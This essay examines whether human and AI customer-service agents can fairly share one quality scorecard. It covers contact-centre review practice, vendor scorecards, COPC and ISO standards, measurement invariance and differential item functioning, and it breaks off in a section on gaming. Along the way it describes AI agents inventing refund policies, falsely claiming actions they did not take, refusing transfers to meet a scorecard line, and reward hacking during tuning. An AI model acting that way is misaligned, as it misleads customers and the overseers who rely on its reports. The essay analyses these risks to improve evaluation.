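# Scoring human and AI customer-service agents with the same rubric, and what it distorts

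## How contact centres score conversations, and three proposals for scoring AI agents

A contact centre is the part of an organisation, or an outside firm working for it, that deals with customers by telephone, chat and email. To check the quality of this work, a reviewer listens to a recorded call or reads a chat transcript and fills in a scorecard (also called a rubric), a list of weighted questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer and gave correct information. The points for each question add up to a score for the conversation.

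Contact centres designed their scorecards for human agents. Many now also run AI agents, which use a large language model to talk with customers. Some managers grade these with the existing scorecard, others add lines to it, and others write a new one. Managers then compare the scores of human and AI agents when deciding how much work to automate, and the scores also affect staff pay and careers, so it matters whether each line measures the same thing in a person and in a machine.

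### How a review works

*Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022) gives the fullest picture of ordinary practice, based on a late 2021 survey of more than 900 executives. Its publisher, COPC, writes management standards for contact centres and certifies centres against them. Of the corporate respondents, 92% had a quality assurance programme. About half (52%) split the reviewing between an independent quality team and the agents' own supervisors, 32% used an internal quality team alone, and 14% used only supervisors. Nearly all reviewed recordings, and half also had reviewers sit beside the agent. In 63% of cases the centre picked conversations at random, but in 25% the reviewer chose them and so could look for good or bad calls.

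Reviewing by hand is slow, and a typical outsourced centre has two quality staff for every 100 frontline staff, according to COPC. Reviewers typically read or hear under 5% of conversations, according to both *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) and McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care*. They can learn little about rare failings from such a sample. If a human agent takes 1,000 calls in a month and reviewers grade ten of them at random, there is about an 82% chance that none of the ten contains a mistake that occurs in one call in fifty.

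Two reviewers who hear the same call should also give it the same score. Centres try to ensure this through calibration, in which reviewers grade the same conversations separately and compare their answers with each other or with a reference score. In the survey, 89% of executives had such a process and 86% thought it effective. But according to COPC's *How Quality Automation Delivers Real Business Value* (2021), the firm assessed its clients' reviewers early that year and found that only about a quarter reached good agreement, although their departments had reported all or nearly all of them as calibrated.

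The measure there was kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). The discount is large for lines that almost everyone passes. If two reviewers each pass 90% of calls on a line, they will agree on 82% of calls even when they mark at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 86% yields a kappa of only 0.22.

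### From answers to a score

Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics*, the manual for one automated scoring product, defines a conversation's score as the points earned divided by the maximum possible, excluding any line that does not apply. For example, if an agent passes seven of ten one-point lines and fails two, and the last does not apply, the score is 7 out of 9, or 78%.

No company uses exactly the illustrative scorecard below, but most of its lines are common on published scorecards. Designers seldom write down why a line exists, so the right-hand column lists the human failing we infer behind each one.

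| Line | Points | Human failing the line is there to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 5 | Answering abruptly, or without giving a name |
| Correct information | 20 | Misremembering a rule, or guessing instead of looking it up |
| Issue resolved | 20 | Getting the caller off the line with the problem still open |
| Empathy statement | 15 | Sounding bored or irritated with someone who is upset |
| Rapport | 5 | Treating the caller as a ticket number |
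| Handle time | 10 | Dawdling, or hunting slowly through unfamiliar systems |
| Hold procedure | 5 | Leaving the caller in silence without explanation |
| Required disclosures | 10 | Skipping legal wording after the hundredth repetition |
| Closing | 10 | Hanging up without stating the next step |
| Identity check | automatic fail | Waving through a caller who sounds genuine |

A human agent who does everything here except offer an empathy statement scores 85. If the call never involved a hold, Google Cloud's rule removes 5 points from both the points earned and the points available, so the score becomes 80 out of 95, or 84%. Forgetting the identity check is an automatic fail, which sets the score to zero because some errors are bad enough that no amount of courtesy should offset them.

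COPC handles the same problem more formally. It sorts critical errors by whether they affect the customer, the business or legal compliance, and requires centres to report each type separately, because an organisation's tolerance for error differs among them. CMS, the US agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, long scored the contractors who answer its calls in a similar way. Reviewers marked privacy as pass or fail, separately from the scores for customer skills and knowledge, and contractors had to reach 90% on each of the three, so good scores on the other two could not hide privacy failures.

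The weights often have little evidence behind them. COPC complains that companies fill their forms with attributes they have never shown to be critical and then weight them arbitrarily, which breaks the link between the quality score and what customers think. In its survey, 22% of executives said that they did not analyse how their quality data related to customer satisfaction, and another 3% did not know whether they did. The 15 points for an empathy statement on the illustrative scorecard likewise reflect somebody's view of good service, which may never have been tested.

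### What managers do with the scores

The official purpose of scoring is coaching. COPC's *RevealCX*, an endorsement of a scoring tool, lists what Release 7.0, the 2021-era standard, required: pass thresholds for each type of critical error, coaching on every conversation that misses its target, more frequent reviews after a fail, and a way to identify staff who fail repeatedly. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that pay and promotion also depend on the scores.

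Staff may see the purpose differently. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) surveyed 2,100 unionised call-centre workers in the United States. About 70% felt that managers used monitoring data primarily for discipline, and about 30% agreed that managers used it to develop skills. The union emailed the survey and roughly 5% of the workforce responded, so aggrieved workers may be over-represented. Still, changing a scorecard can affect workers' livelihoods.

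### Measures that sit beside the scorecard

Centres track several numbers that need no reviewer. Handle time is how long an agent spends on one contact, and it depends heavily on the business. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* gives averages of 6 to 8 minutes in financial services and 12 to 18 in technical support. Handle time also depends on case mix, the blend of easy and hard contacts an agent receives. The customer rating is the score a customer gives afterwards, either for satisfaction (often on a scale of 1 to 5) or for how likely they are to recommend the company.

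A repeat contact occurs when a customer comes back about the same issue within a set period, and centres take it as a sign that the issue wasn't resolved the first time. The length of that period strongly affects the result. COPC found that customers reported a first-contact resolution rate of 46% by telephone, whereas 60% of executives said their own centre's rate was above 60%. The firm attributes the gap to measurement techniques such as counting every customer who does not call back within 24 hours as a success.

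Automation brought two more measures. The self-service rate, also called containment or deflection, is the share of contacts that end without a human agent. It includes customers who give up and close the chat window as well as satisfied ones. The escalation rate is the share of conversations that an AI agent passes to a human agent. Kaizo, which sells automated scoring, warns in its guide *How to Measure AI Agent Performance* that a high self-service rate with low resolution means the AI agent is turning customers away. It adds that an escalation rate can be too low as well as too high.

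Automation has also changed reviewing, through the LLM judge, a large language model that grades a conversation against a scorecard. It reads the transcript and answers each line of the scorecard. In the set-up that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues examined, the judge gave a yes or no for each line, a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and coaching notes on strengths and weaknesses. Such a judge can grade every conversation, which removes the sampling problem, but it makes errors of its own. It can also grade both human and AI agents at almost no extra cost, which is the main reason a common scorecard has become practical.

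### Published scorecards, line by line

Calabrio's *Omni Agent Quality Scorecard Templates* allow the most direct comparison. Calabrio, which sells software for managing contact-centre staff and quality, promises the "same quality lens" for people and AI agents, but it provides separate sets of scorecards for each in ten lines of business. The pair for banking looks like this.

| Matter | Human agent | AI agent |
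|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifies the customer by PIN or security questions | Uses earlier account details without making the customer verify again |
| Accuracy | Gives complete and accurate information | Gives accurate, compliant guidance or next steps |
| Limits of knowledge | Uses affirmative, "can do" language | Communicates uncertainty about pricing or eligibility |
| Emotion | Expresses gratitude throughout the call | Reassures, does not dismiss complaints, adapts tone to fraud or denials |
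| Transfers | No line | Minimises transfers to a banker or specialist |
| Selling | Recommends further products | No line |
| Ending | Summarises, checks for other needs, thanks the customer | Leaves clear expectations for follow-up |

Only accuracy and parts of the ending appear on both cards. The two cards even conflict on candour. A human banker earns credit for affirmative language, and on Calabrio's service-desk card a human agent loses credit for telling a caller that something is beyond their help. Every industry's AI card except the hospital one has a line that rewards admitting uncertainty. That is sensible because language models tend to answer confidently whether or not they are right, but customers would presumably like candour from people too.

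The weights differ as much as the wording. Each AI card has five sections of 20 points: context handling, customer effort, customer frustration, language and tone, and resolution. The human cards give more weight to procedure. The government services card allots 25 points to the opening script, 35 to verification, 20 to call control and 20 to closing. Within these sections, an agent earns 2 points for confirming that all the citizen's needs have been dealt with and 3 for thanking the citizen for calling. The card also awards full points for lines that do not apply, the reverse of Google Cloud's rule. An agent who never puts anyone on hold therefore gets the 3 points for asking permission first, as an AI agent graded on that card would on every call.

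Some lines on the AI cards look hastily written. All ten cards include a question on whether the customer expressed frustration, concern or something similar, and as printed a "yes" earns full marks. Calabrio probably meant the question as a filter for the line after it, but taken literally, it lets an AI agent gain marks by upsetting customers.

The banking line on transfers is a more serious problem, because an AI agent can satisfy it by refusing to transfer a customer it cannot help. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) describes a different design and lists the questions put to automated judges. For ordinary calls, the judge receives the transcript and answers yes or no on each service criterion and each procedural step, such as the identity check. For AI agents, the judge also receives the agent's instructions, the company's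 policies and a log of the commands the system sent to other software. It decides whether the customer's task was completed, with "appropriately transferred" and "appropriately out of scope" as answers separate from failure. It also decides whether the agent claimed an action it did not perform, which a transcript alone cannot show because a false "I have refunded your card" reads the same as a true one.

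### One standard for every agent

The intuitive case for scoring human and AI agents with the same rubric is that a scorecard describes what the customer is owed, which doesn't depend on which agent responds. A customer who receives the wrong refund loses the same amount whoever made the mistake, and the company's legal duties are not reduced when software answers. Calabrio's *Omni Agent Performance Scorecard Templates* argues that a quality strategy should apply equally to human and AI agents if customers are to trust the service.

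Another argument for a common standard is that many centres grade their staff but not their AI agents. Webex (2026), Cisco's contact-centre business, calls this a critical blind spot and sells a tool that scores every conversation, whether a person or an AI agent handles it. A common standard also makes comparisons fairer, because the team that runs the AI agent can't write its own, easier scorecard.

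The most thorough version comes from Observe.AI, the firm where Mayilvaghanan and colleagues work. *Redefining QA* (Koehl, 2025) describes one evaluation engine with three pillars. Conversational proficiency covers clarity, accuracy, compliance and empathy. Operational performance covers response times, reliability, error handling and the quality of tool integration. Goal attainment covers outcomes such as a resolved issue or a booked appointment. The engine scores human agents, voice systems and chat systems on the same rubrics.

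The middle pillar suits human agents less well because it includes response time and tool integration. Engineers specify both in a machine, but a human agent with a slow computer has little control over either. Observe.AI's system also rewrites the rubric automatically when a customer changes an agent's configuration. This keeps the rubric relevant, but scores from before and after the change no longer use the same standard.

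### A shared core with lines for each kind

Intercom, which sells customer-service software and an AI agent, proposes a compromise in *Run One QA System Across AI and Human Support Conversations*. Human and AI agents share four criteria: accuracy of the answer, compliance with policy, whether the problem was solved, and clarity. Human agents are also scored on rapport and calming angry customers, and AI agents on using the right source and escalating at the right moment. Intercom warns against fully separate scorecards because they make it impossible to compare the accuracy of AI and human agents on, for example, billing questions. It also warns against expecting machine speed from people or human empathy from machines.

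The strength of this approach is that it uses the core to compare human and AI agents and the specific lines to improve each. Correcting one help article may fix every later AI conversation on that topic, while coaching one person improves only that person's calls. On the illustrative scorecard, the core would be correct information, issue resolved and required disclosures, worth 50 points together, and a failed identity check would still fail the whole conversation automatically.

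Intercom, unlike the other vendors, warns against comparing failure counts when reviewers grade different shares of AI and human conversations. If they grade all of 10,000 AI conversations and 5% of 10,000 human ones, and 3% of each are bad, the reports will show 300 AI failures and 15 human failures. Comparing rates instead fixes this, but only if the human sample is random.

How the extra rubric lines are divided between human and AI agents is open to dispute. AI agents meet angry customers too, and Intercom gives no reason for scoring only human agents on calming them. A shared core also doesn't help a manager who looks only at the total, because the human and AI totals include different lines.

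### A separate scorecard for AI agents

The strongest argument for scoring human and AI agents separately is that they make different mistakes. Kaizo's *The AI Agent Scorecard* gives the example of a human agent under pressure, who may be curt but will rarely invent a refund policy, whereas an AI agent is almost never curt but may confidently state a made-up policy. A scorecard written for people therefore assigns many of its points to mistakes that AI agents rarely make, and too few to the ones they do make.

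On the illustrative scorecard, an AI agent that invents a refund policy loses the 20 points for correct information but still scores 80 if it is warm and quick and leaves the customer content. A human agent who solves the problem correctly but brusquely, with no proper greeting, empathy statement or rapport, scores 75. On the 50 core points alone, the human agent scores 50 and the AI agent 30, which suggests that Intercom's arrangement would catch this case, but only if the reviewer noticed that the policy was invented. A reviewer who has only the transcript can easily miss a plausible invented policy, so Kaizo wants a line specifically for checking each claim about policy.

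Kaizo would drop four sorts of line from an AI agent's card:

- warmth of tone, because the system's instructions fix it and it barely varies
- effort and initiative, which assume a person choosing to do more
- adherence to a memorised script
- personal development

Kaizo would instead score whether every factual claim is true and whether the agent follows policy, stays within its authority, escalates correctly, is honest about uncertainty, and safely handles sensitive requests, such as those involving self-harm or fraud. It also wants reviewers to cover every AI conversation, arguing that a flaw in the instructions produces the same error hundreds of times and that a 2% sample will usually miss the pattern. The claim about sampling is too strong, because a 2% random sample will usually contain at least one instance of an error that occurs hundreds of times, though a reviewer may take a single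 instance for a one-off.

Microsoft regards handle time and customer ratings as trailing signals that cannot show whether an AI agent is competent. It proposes a composite score for how well the agent understands, reasons and responds. The score includes speech recognition errors and the delay before each reply, which supervisors would not put on a human agent's scorecard.

Kaizo's advice is inconsistent. In its guide to measuring performance, it tells managers to use one scorecard for both human and AI agents, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in quality, and calls a comparison on different scales meaningless. That guide also lists tone among the criteria, although Kaizo's other guide dismisses tone as telling a reviewer little. The two recommendations are compatible if the separate card is for finding faults in the AI agent and a common one is for comparing it with the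 staff. Kaizo nowhere says this, but its separate card does keep a "spine" of lines that apply to everyone: resolution, correctness, appropriate treatment and efficiency for the customer. In practice, this is close to Intercom's shared core. Calabrio has moved the opposite way, from a common lens in its introduction to separate cards on its pages. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, and is about which lines belong in the core and whether anyone should compare total scores.

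All of these firms sell scoring tools, and Observe.AI and Intercom also sell AI agents. Kaizo argues that a vendor should not grade its own AI agent, which is a fair point but also promotes Kaizo, since it sells no AI agents. The firms' documents are good evidence of what contact centres are being offered, but not of its effects, because none of them reports a trial in which one kind of scorecard led to better service than another. Kaizo does cite an 8% rise in quality score at one client, the software company UiPath, but a higher score does not necessarily mean that customers received better service.

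### What the standards require

One contact-centre standard now covers AI agents explicitly. COPC released version 8.0 of its customer experience standard on 11 February 2026, according to Colvin (2026), *COPC Inc. Announces the New COPC Customer Experience (CX) Standard, Release 8.0*. COPC's *Key Updates at a glance* sets out the principle that the same performance standards apply whether a human or a technology serves the customer. AI systems must meet the same training and verification requirements as staff, and a centre must take any person or technology that makes frequent errors off customer work until the cause has been addressed. From January 2027, COPC will certify centres only against this release (*Release 8.0 Frequently Asked Questions*).

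This supports the one-standard proposal at the level of management, but it does not provide a common scorecard. Centres may choose their own metrics if these meet the standard's intent, so a centre could presumably comply with separate scorecards for its staff and its AI agents.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is further behind in covering automated agents. The current edition, ISO's *Customer contact centres* (2017), applies to all interaction channels, but its scope does not mention automated agents. ISO approved a revision as a new project on 17 April 2026, and the draft scope in ISO's *Contact centres* includes "human-assisted, automated or digitally enabled interactions". A companion part, for companies that hire contact centres, reached the working-draft stage on 18 November 2026, but the scope in ISO's *Customer contact centres* still mentions only voice and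 non-voice media.

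## Why the same score can mean different things for a person and an AI agent

The firms that sell scorecards disagree about which criteria can apply to both human and AI agents, and none offers a test that would settle the question. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits, has such tests. Exam designers have long had to check whether an exam works the same way for two groups, such as native speakers and learners of the language. They call this property measurement invariance.

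### What invariance requires

Let q be the true quality of a conversation, which nobody observes directly, and g the group that handled it, human or AI. A scorecard has measurement invariance if, at every level of quality,

P(score | q, g) = P(score | q)

The condition is that conversations of the same quality have the same chance of getting each score, whether a person or an AI agent handled them. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, wrote this condition as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) and credited it to earlier work by Mellenbergh.

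A scorecard is invariant if equally good conversations tend to get the same score whether a person or an AI agent handled them. The two groups can still have different averages. If AI agents serve customers worse, an invariant scorecard will correctly give them lower scores.

For a score to mean the same thing for human and AI agents, conversations of equal quality must have the same spread of scores as well as the same average. The spread matters wherever a centre uses a pass mark. Meredith considered a weaker condition that compares only averages, and objected that people with the same qualifications would then have different chances of selection if one group's scores varied more. Suppose that conversations of a certain quality average 80 points for both human and AI agents, but with a standard deviation of 4 points in one group and 10 in the other. If the scores follow a bell curve and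 the pass mark is 75, about 89% of the first group's conversations pass and 69% of the second's. Among poorer conversations that average 70, the figures are 11% and 31%. More good conversations fail and more poor ones pass in the group with the wider spread, and a manager who compares only the averages would not see this.

A manager also uses the scorecard to infer a conversation's quality from its score. That inference depends on how common bad conversations are in each group, so even with a fair scorecard, a pass can be less reassuring for one group than for the other. Suppose an invariant scorecard passes 90% of sound conversations and 20% of bad ones, whoever handles them. If 10% of the human agents' conversations are bad, then 2.4% of their passes are bad conversations. If 30% of the AI agent's conversations are bad, then 8.7% of its passes are.

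### Lines that work differently for each group

Invariance can fail on one line of the rubric and hold on the others. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, or DIF. An "item" is a single test question, which corresponds here to a rubric line. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) showed how to look for DIF with a technique that medical statisticians had devised for studying disease.

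To apply this method to a scorecard, an analyst would sort conversations into bands by their score on all the other lines, so that each band holds conversations of roughly equal quality. The analyst then counts how many human and AI conversations in each band passed and failed the line being tested, and pools the counts into one odds ratio. The ratio is close to 1 if the line works the same way for both groups. Suppose that in every band human agents pass the empathy line 80% of the time and the AI agent passes it 98% of the time. The odds of passing are then 4 to 1 for the people and 49 to 1 for the AI agent, a ratio of about 12. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) follows guidelines that classify a ratio of 2 as already a large effect.

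A gap in pass rates doesn't by itself prove differential item functioning (DIF). *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, which is a gap that reflects a real difference between the groups. If AI agents are more courteous, and courtesy is part of what the centre means by quality, they deserve the extra points. Those points become a problem when the centre treats courtesy as a sign of something else.

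When a human agent leaves out an empathy statement, it is often a sign of problems elsewhere in the call, because the tiredness or haste that may lie behind the omission can also spoil the substance. An AI agent makes the statement because its instructions call for one, whether or not the refund information that follows is true. Once the AI agent passes this rubric item 99% of the time, reviewers can hardly use it to tell the agent's good conversations from its bad ones.

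If human agents pass a 15-point line 80% of the time, they average 12 points on it, with a standard deviation of 6. An AI agent that passes it 99% of the time averages 14.85, nearly three points more, with a standard deviation of 1.5. On the illustrative 100-point scorecard, greeting, empathy, rapport and closing are worth 35 points together. An AI agent that always passes them in effect starts at 35, and its score can vary between conversations only on the other 65 points.

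Cases that an agent cannot fail inflate human agents' scores too. The National Audit Office's *HMRC* (2024), an audit of customer service at the UK tax authority, reports that 97% of the cases HMRC reviewed in 2023-24 were financially accurate. But the sample included queries that could not have been financially inaccurate, such as a change of address.

Zeinfeld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first DIF analysis comparing people and chatbots. They took a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had answered and gave it 20 times each to six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They did the same with the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but their results on some questions differed much more. The chatbots answered one question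 correctly 98% of the time, compared with 48% for the students, and another 24% of the time, compared with 66% for the students.

The researchers then used logistic regression to compare how students and chatbots did on each question when they had the same score on the remaining questions. It flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions, four in the chatbots' favour and six against them, and ten of the 40 exam questions. To check for false alarms, they repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen human test-takers in place of the chatbots. The older Mantel-Haenszel procedure still flagged questions, although both groups were now human, while the regression flagged none on the entrance exam. The few chemistry questions that the regression repeatedly flagged by mistake had barely separated strong students from weak ones. A contact centre could run the same check by randomly splitting its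 own staff into two groups.

Two chemistry experts looked at the flagged questions. The chatbots did well when the wrong answers were designed to tempt students with common misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They did badly on diagrams and on questions that depended on subtle wording. Those tempting wrong answers resemble scorecard items meant to catch human failings, because a high mark on either shows only that the machine lacks a human weakness. The study is limited because it pooled old and new chatbots of very different ability, and the newer ones may have been trained on the questions.

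### Whether a human test measures anything in a language model

Some researchers doubt whole tests, not only single questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a test's scores have meaning only for the population on which it was calibrated, and that nobody should read a language model's score as a measure of a human trait without validating the test again. They consider measurement invariance necessary for any comparison between people and models.

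Personality questionnaires are a good example. They ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and designers word some statements in reverse and flip those answers when scoring. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the flipped ones, for an average of 3. That is close to the human average, so the model appears to have a normal personality even though its answers didn't depend on what the statements said.

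In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared how 56 models and 20,993 people answered a 300-statement personality questionnaire. Some statements were reversed, so that agreeing with them indicated less of a trait. People who agree that they worry about things, for example, tend to disagree that they keep their cool. Across the five traits, the correlation between ordinary and reversed statements ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among people but from +0.61 to +0.81 among models, because a model that rated one kind of statement highly tended to rate the other highly too. This tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. The commercial models showed it less than the open ones, but still more than the average person.

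Agreement among a test's questions is not enough to show that the test works for AI models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models' answers scored well on a standard measure of internal consistency but lacked the structure found in people's answers. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. They concluded that the tests need adapting before they are used on models.

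This evidence applies only partly to contact centres. In a questionnaire, a model describes itself, whereas a reviewer grades what an agent did and can check whether a refund figure was right without a theory of personality. The doubts therefore apply more to rubric lines that stand for an attitude, such as rapport, than to lines that record something the customer is owed. Even so, Noor, Rao Hill and Troshani built a separate scale in *Developing a service quality scale for artificial intelligence service agents* because they found no existing one that fully captured the quality of service from AI agents.

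Adding lines that work like the reversed statements could also improve scorecards. On most scorecards, an agreeable manner raises the score on many lines but never lowers it. A line such as "Did the agent mention the unwelcome rule that applied?" would lower the score of an agent, human or AI, that is agreeable at the expense of the facts.

### An invented rule that passes

The next three examples use made-up figures to show how a shared scorecard can mislead even when reviewers apply it correctly. The first uses the earlier illustrative scorecard, on which an answer that invents a refund rule can still score 80, and compares that answer with an honest one under a pass mark of 75.

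| What the agent does | Points lost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteously and quickly invents a refund rule | Correct information (20) | 80 | Pass |
| Courteously explains that it must check and call back | Issue resolved (20), handle time (10) | 70 | Fail |

The second customer has to wait but will get the right answer, while the first hangs up content and may later find that no refund is coming. The score of 80 also assumes that the reviewer notices the false rule. A reviewer who misses it gives 100, and one who notices it and realises that a false rule resolves nothing deducts the 20 points for resolution as well, giving 60.

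If human agents rarely invent policy, as Kaizo maintains, their scores of 80 will mostly come from smaller mistakes, such as a missed greeting and empathy statement, while the AI agent's may come from invented policy. The scorecard looks even-handed because either kind of agent could make either kind of mistake, but a manager who treats the two scores as equal will in that case underrate the human agents.

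Moving the pass mark cannot fix this, because any mark low enough to pass the honest conversation also passes the one with the invented rule. Changing the weights can fix it, by raising the points for correct information and shrinking the other lines in proportion. The honest conversation scores higher than the invented one once correct information is worth more than about 27 points. At 34 points, the honest conversation scores just over 75 and passes, while the invented one scores 66 and fails. A simpler remedy is to make an invented policy an automatic fail, but the centre would then have to distinguish an invention from a slip over a minor detail, or it will give good calls by human agents a zero too.

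### When the AI agent takes the easy contacts

Suppose that human agents handle 800 easy contacts, spending 4 minutes on each and satisfying 90% of the customers. They also handle 200 hard contacts, spending 12 minutes on each and satisfying 60%. The centre then gives 700 of the easy contacts to an AI agent, which satisfies 85% of those customers.

| | Contacts | Average handle time | Satisfied customers |
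|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents, before | 800 easy, 200 hard | 5.6 minutes | 84% |
| Human agents, after | 100 easy, 200 hard | 9.3 minutes | 70% |
| AI agent | 700 easy | not given | 85% |

The human agents now look slower and worse only because their case mix has changed. Each of them handles every kind of contact as before. The AI agent appears to beat them by 15 points, but it is 5 points behind on easy contacts, the only ones both handle. Satisfaction across all 1,000 customers has fallen from 84% to 80.5%, which can't be seen from either group's average. The change in case mix can also lead to staffing mistakes, because the human agents have lost 70% of their contacts, but those contacts took up only half of their working time.

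The remedy is to compare the two kinds of agent on similar contacts, which have to be grouped by what the customer first asked. Grouping them by how the contact went will distort the result. For instance, if a centre counts every contact that the AI agent escalates as hard, the AI agent's failures on easy contacts move from its record to the human agents' record, along with customers who have already lost patience. Better still, the centre can assign contacts at random before either kind of agent has seen them. No adjustment can estimate how the AI agent would do on the 200 hard contacts, because it has never taken one.

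Something similar may have happened at HMRC, which steered people with simple queries towards its website and app. *Taxpayers let down by Poor HMRC customer service* reports that between 2019-20 and 2022-23 the number of calls advisers answered fell by 22%, but the average call lengthened by 21%, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds. The hours advisers spent on calls therefore fell by only 6%.

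Calls could have become longer because the mix of cases changed or because the work slowed. The Jersey Evening Post reported both possibilities, along with a change in what customers were raising. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC find out why calls had become so much longer. It also found that 88% of people who used digital services achieved what they needed that day, compared with 71% of those whose calls an adviser handled. If the harder queries go to advisers, that gap isn't evidence that digital services serve people better.

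### A rare fault that reaches thousands of customers

Suppose an AI agent gives a wrong answer in 0.2% of its conversations, always on the same point. If reviewers grade a random sample of 200 conversations, the chance that none contains the wrong answer is 0.998^200, or about 67%. In a million conversations, 2,000 customers would get it.

The sample has only about a 6% chance of containing the fault at least twice, which might let a reviewer see a pattern. Reviewers would need about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. HMRC reviews about 0.1% of its contacts, according to the National Audit Office. At that rate, a centre with a million conversations would grade 1,000 and still have a 14% chance of missing the fault.

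Human agents could also give 2,000 wrong answers in a million, but these would usually be many different mistakes, because people learn the rules separately and forget different parts of them. If a centre has 500 human agents, each with a 2% chance of misremembering a certain refund rule, about ten will have it wrong, and about 2% of the customers who ask will hear the wrong rule. If a single AI version answers everyone and has the same 2% chance of having the rule wrong, the expected error rate is the same. But every conversation uses the same model, instructions and help articles, so probably no customer will hear the wrong rule, but if the AI does have it wrong, nearly everyone who asks will. Its answers can still vary, since models choose their words partly at random and customers phrase their questions differently.

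Experiments support the idea that one model varies less than a group of people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares human answers to 14 questionnaire items with those of a language model playing different people. It measures variation with infit, a statistic that is about 1 when answers scatter as much as expected and lower when they are too predictable. Human infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27, while the model's was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the items. The other two items concerned malware, and on those the model treated the task as far harder than people reported it to be. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) also lists reduced variability among the main ways simulated test-takers differ from real ones.

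Using a second AI company's model as well may give a centre limited protection, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will agree more than a simple baseline predicts just because some questions are harder than others, so the size of the excess depends on the baseline. None of these studies covers a company's own refund rules, where the most likely shared cause of error is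 a wrong help article, which would mislead human agents too.

Because an AI agent repeats its mistakes, they are also easier to find. If it has a rule wrong, a tester who asks about that rule will probably find out on the first attempt, whereas asking one of 500 human agents reveals little about the other 499.

### Testing for invariance and adjusting the scorecard

A defender of shared scorecards can reply that all these problems are open to testing and correction. Psychometricians don't give up on comparing two countries because a questionnaire might work differently in each. Wu, Li and Zumbo insist that researchers should never assume comparability without evidence, but they also explain how to obtain the evidence, by fitting the same statistical model to each group and checking whether its parameters match. In the simple version that Sühr and colleagues use, the score on a line is

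X = α + λq + ε

Here α is the rubric line's starting score, λ is how steeply that score rises with quality, and ε is noise. A courtesy line that an AI agent always passes would have a high α and a λ near zero.

Not every line of the scorecard has to work the same way for people and AI agents. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, describe how partial invariance can support a common scale. A centre could use the lines that work the same way in both groups to link the two sets of scores, then reweight or drop the rest. If equally good conversations scored six points higher when an AI agent handled them, the centre could set the AI agent's pass mark six points higher to hold both groups to the same standard.

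This is a good reply, but it needs a measure of quality from outside the scorecard. The usual DIF methods match conversations by their score on the other lines. If nearly every line favours the AI agent by a similar amount, the matching hides the advantage and no single line stands out. The centre would have to match on something else, such as whether the refund arrived or an expert's verdict based on the company's records. That costs more than ordinary reviewing, but a sample of conversations would be enough.

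It is also unclear how large a sample of AI agents a centre has. Five hundred human agents are 500 people, but a million conversations with one AI version may be closer to a million observations of one individual. Sühr and colleagues list this as an open problem. Zeinfeld and colleagues handled it by treating 20 runs of each chatbot as 20 students, which shows how consistent each chatbot is but not how the next one will behave. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between two groups but no longer be invariant when those groups are subdivided. A result for "AI agents" therefore may not hold for each version, and a pass mark set for one version may be wrong after an update.

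We can use theory to identify which rubric lines are most likely to cause trouble, but not to determine how much trouble they cause, how often a given AI agent invents rules, or whether courteous human agents really are more careful. If a centre's staff recite their empathy statements out of habit, scoring them and the AI agent on the empathy line is fair, but its 15 points are equally uninformative about both.

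## How measures get gamed, by workers and in the tuning of AI agents

The examples so far assumed that nobody was trying to score well. But human agents' pay and careers may depend on their scores, and the companies that build AI agents want high scores too. Either incentive can lead to gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, or while making that worse. Economists have long studied gaming by workers, and machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called reward hacking.

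### Why a stronger reward can make work worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. Both are valuable to the employer, who can measure only the first, with some random error ε:

x = t₁ + ε

The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of x. In a contact centre, t₁ might be effort spent on finishing calls quickly, and t₂ effort spent on making sure that customers understand the answer. A higher bonus draws more effort into speed. If the two tasks compete for the worker's attention, it also draws effort away from explanation. The bonus that is best for employer and worker together is

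α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

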